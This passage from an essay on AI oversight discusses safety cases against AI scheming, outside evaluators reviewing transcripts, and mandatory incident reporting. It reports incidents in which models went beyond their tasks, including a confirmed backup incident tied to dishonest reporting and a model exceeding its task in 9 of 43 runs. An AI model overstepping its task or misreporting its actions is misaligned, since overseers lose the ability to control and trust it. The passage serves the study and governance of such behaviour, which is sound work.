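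Barrett and colleagues have worked out the method for a simple control system, but not yet for groups of AI agents or systems that improve themselves. The method also does not deal with alignment. A company should therefore add an entry to its list for harmful events that fit no indicator, and report them to the same readers.

### Safety cases, outside evaluators and incident reports

An indicator is more useful if some decision already depends on the assumption it tests. A safety case of the kind OpenAI has proposed would create that link. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets out such arguments, including the argument that a model is unable to scheme. It lists the assumptions behind them and acknowledges that many had not yet been confidently satisfied. If a safety case relied on the model reporting honestly, the confirmed incident with the backup would immediately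 weaken it, and the company would have to repair the argument or stop relying on it. But a long, well-argued safety case could itself become a new Concept. Somani and colleagues recommend that safety cases be validated, and someone other than the developer should do this.

Outside evaluators can review the evidence without profiting from the model. After the July incident, a few researchers at both AISI and Anthropic could study the unredacted transcripts, and the two organisations published separate analyses. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for a third review. Preparing for outside scrutiny can also help, as Anthropic came across the transcripts containing its fourth incident while assembling material for METR. But evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them, and they may share its beliefs about what models can do.

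Incident reports would supply the missing base rates. AISI published its account a week after its security team noticed the July activity. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs. Because Anthropic gave the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, other evaluators can estimate how common the behaviour is under those conditions.

Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider making such reports mandatory and protect employees who disclose risks. If the reports covered only serious incidents, they would have the same gap as the histories of famous surprise attacks. They should also cover confirmed signs that a company decided were harmless, with its explanation and the result of any follow-up test. After a few years, researchers could count how often those explanations were wrong.
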